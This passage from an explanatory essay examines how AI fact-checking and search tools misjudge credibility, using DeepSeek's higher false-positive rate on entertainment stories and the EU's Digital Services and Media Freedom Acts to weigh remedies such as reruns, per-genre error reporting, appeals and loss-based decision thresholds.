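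The search also has to include the right sites. A list of approved publishers, like the one behind NewsGuard's chatbot, would exclude a site like the Beacon, but also accurate outlets that nobody has rated. If a small gossip site were the first to report a true story, the system might find no evidence for it. An approved list therefore needs a way for unrated outlets to submit their records for review.

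### Unverified stories, second runs and separate error rates

An "unverified" verdict would suit many of the stories that models in Lai's experiment called fake because they concerned private life. It would help the writers of those stories only if the platform treated them differently from fakes, for example by not pushing them as far down readers' feeds. The platform should also publish how often each genre receives the verdict, because models that often called entertainment stories "fake" could call them "unverified" just as often.

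A warning also has to appear where readers will see it. Meta AI repeated the story about Ukrainian soldiers first, and its warning that it could not find official confirmation did not appear until the sixth paragraph.

Running a model twice can protect writers from some wrong flags that occur by chance. If a platform had flagged entertainment articles only when DeepSeek labeled them fake in both of Lai's runs, wrong flags would have fallen from 249 to 155, and the false-positive rate from 17.5 to 10.9 percent. The platform would need to rerun only the flagged articles, so the extra computation would be modest. But the rule would probably let more fakes through, because DeepSeek's correct flags may vary just as much between runs. It also could not correct a bias against gossip that persisted across runs.

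Lai recommends reporting false-positive rates separately for each genre. To do this, a platform needs enough true stories to tell a real gap between genres from chance. For example, it would need about 560 independently checked true stories in each genre to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 7.4 and 12.4 percent.

The platform should report missed fakes in the same way, since it could otherwise improve its figures by flagging almost nothing. It could make the same comparison for dialects or types of outlet. A gap would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of bias.

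### Appeals and European law

Some errors will remain after all these measures, so writers need a way to appeal, though appeals correct only the errors that someone contests. If writers appealed one in ten of DeepSeek's 17,500 wrong flags and every appeal succeeded, 15,750 would remain. If they appealed all 17,500 and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take more than 2,900 hours. Human reviewers may also treat gossip as less credible, as the model does. They should examine the evidence before they see the model's verdict.

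The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, makes some of these protections mandatory. Services that host users' content must give a user specific reasons when they remove or demote a post for being illegal or breaking their rules. They must also explain any use of automated tools in the decision. A model's one-sentence rationale would be a poor basis for such an explanation.

All but the smallest online platforms must let users file complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they cannot decide those complaints by software alone. Users can also take disputes to certified outside bodies, whose decisions are not binding.

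The act also requires reports on the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language, but not by genre. A platform with DeepSeek's error rates could therefore comply without revealing the gap between entertainment and hard news.

Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has given recognized media extra protection on very large platforms. To qualify, a media organization must declare that it is editorially independent of governments and political parties, discloses its ownership, and answers to a regulator or follows a widely recognized system of editorial standards. It must also declare that it does not publish AI-generated content without human review. Before a platform removes or demotes the organization's content for breaking its terms, it must normally give reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply.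 The exceptions include measures against what the Digital Services Act calls systemic risks, which could cover some disinformation.

These rules give legal weight to a kind of status, so an accurate blogger who belongs to no press body may not qualify. But they do not rank genres, and a celebrity magazine that meets the conditions can qualify. The conditions concern whether anyone can hold the publisher to account, which is a better reason to trust it than the seriousness of its subjects.

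Neither procedure helps much when an AI search tool leaves a website out of an answer. The website's owner has posted nothing on the service that could be restricted, and usually will not know that the tool considered the site.

### Matching the remedy to the use

How sure a system should be before it acts depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let $L_t$ be the harm of acting against a true story and $L_f$ the harm of leaving a fake alone. The system should act only if the probability that the story is fake exceeds

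$$\frac{L_t}{L_t + L_f}$$

If removing a true story is nine times as harmful as leaving up a fake, removal is justified only when the chance that the story is fake is above 90 percent. If an unnecessary human check does a quarter as much harm as leaving up a fake, the threshold for a check is 20 percent. If wrongly labeling a story "fake" in public does as much harm as leaving up a fake, the threshold for a label is 50 percent. In the example where 10 percent of entertainment stories were fake, a flag from DeepSeek meant about a 25 percent chance that the story was fake, which would justify a human check but not a label or removal.

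The table suggests how much source information to use in each case and which remedies fit best.

| Use | Main harm from an error | Use of source information | Suitable remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | A true story disappears | To decide what to check | Evidence search, human decision, reasons and appeal |
| Ranking in search | Readers never see an accurate source | Ownership and record of accuracy | Label-swap tests, review of unrated sites |
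| Labeling | Readers distrust a true story | Shown openly to readers | "Unverified" option, reasons beside the label |
| Peer review | A sound paper gets a lower score | Very little | Hidden names, human decision |

Removing a story requires the strongest evidence about the story itself. An outlet's poor record can justify a closer look, but the story may still be true. Ranking can rely more on a source's record, because a search tool has to put something first and cannot investigate every page. Before releasing such a tool, a developer could test it with outlets' names shown, hidden and swapped, as Khan and colleagues did, and compare the effect of the names with the outlets' records.

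Labels like NewsGuard's can use source ratings more freely, because readers can see the rating and decide how much it matters. But the label should not suggest that anyone has checked the particular story.

Credibility systems need authors' names least in peer review. Knowing who wrote a paper did not help the human reviewers in Pleskac and colleagues' field experiment, so hiding names would probably do little harm.

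Literature search is harder to classify because people want different things from it. Jinadu and colleagues do not count it as bias when a model uses citation counts to find highly cited work that a user asked for. A search tool could judge relevance from titles and abstracts alone, then show the citation counts and let the user decide whether to sort by them.
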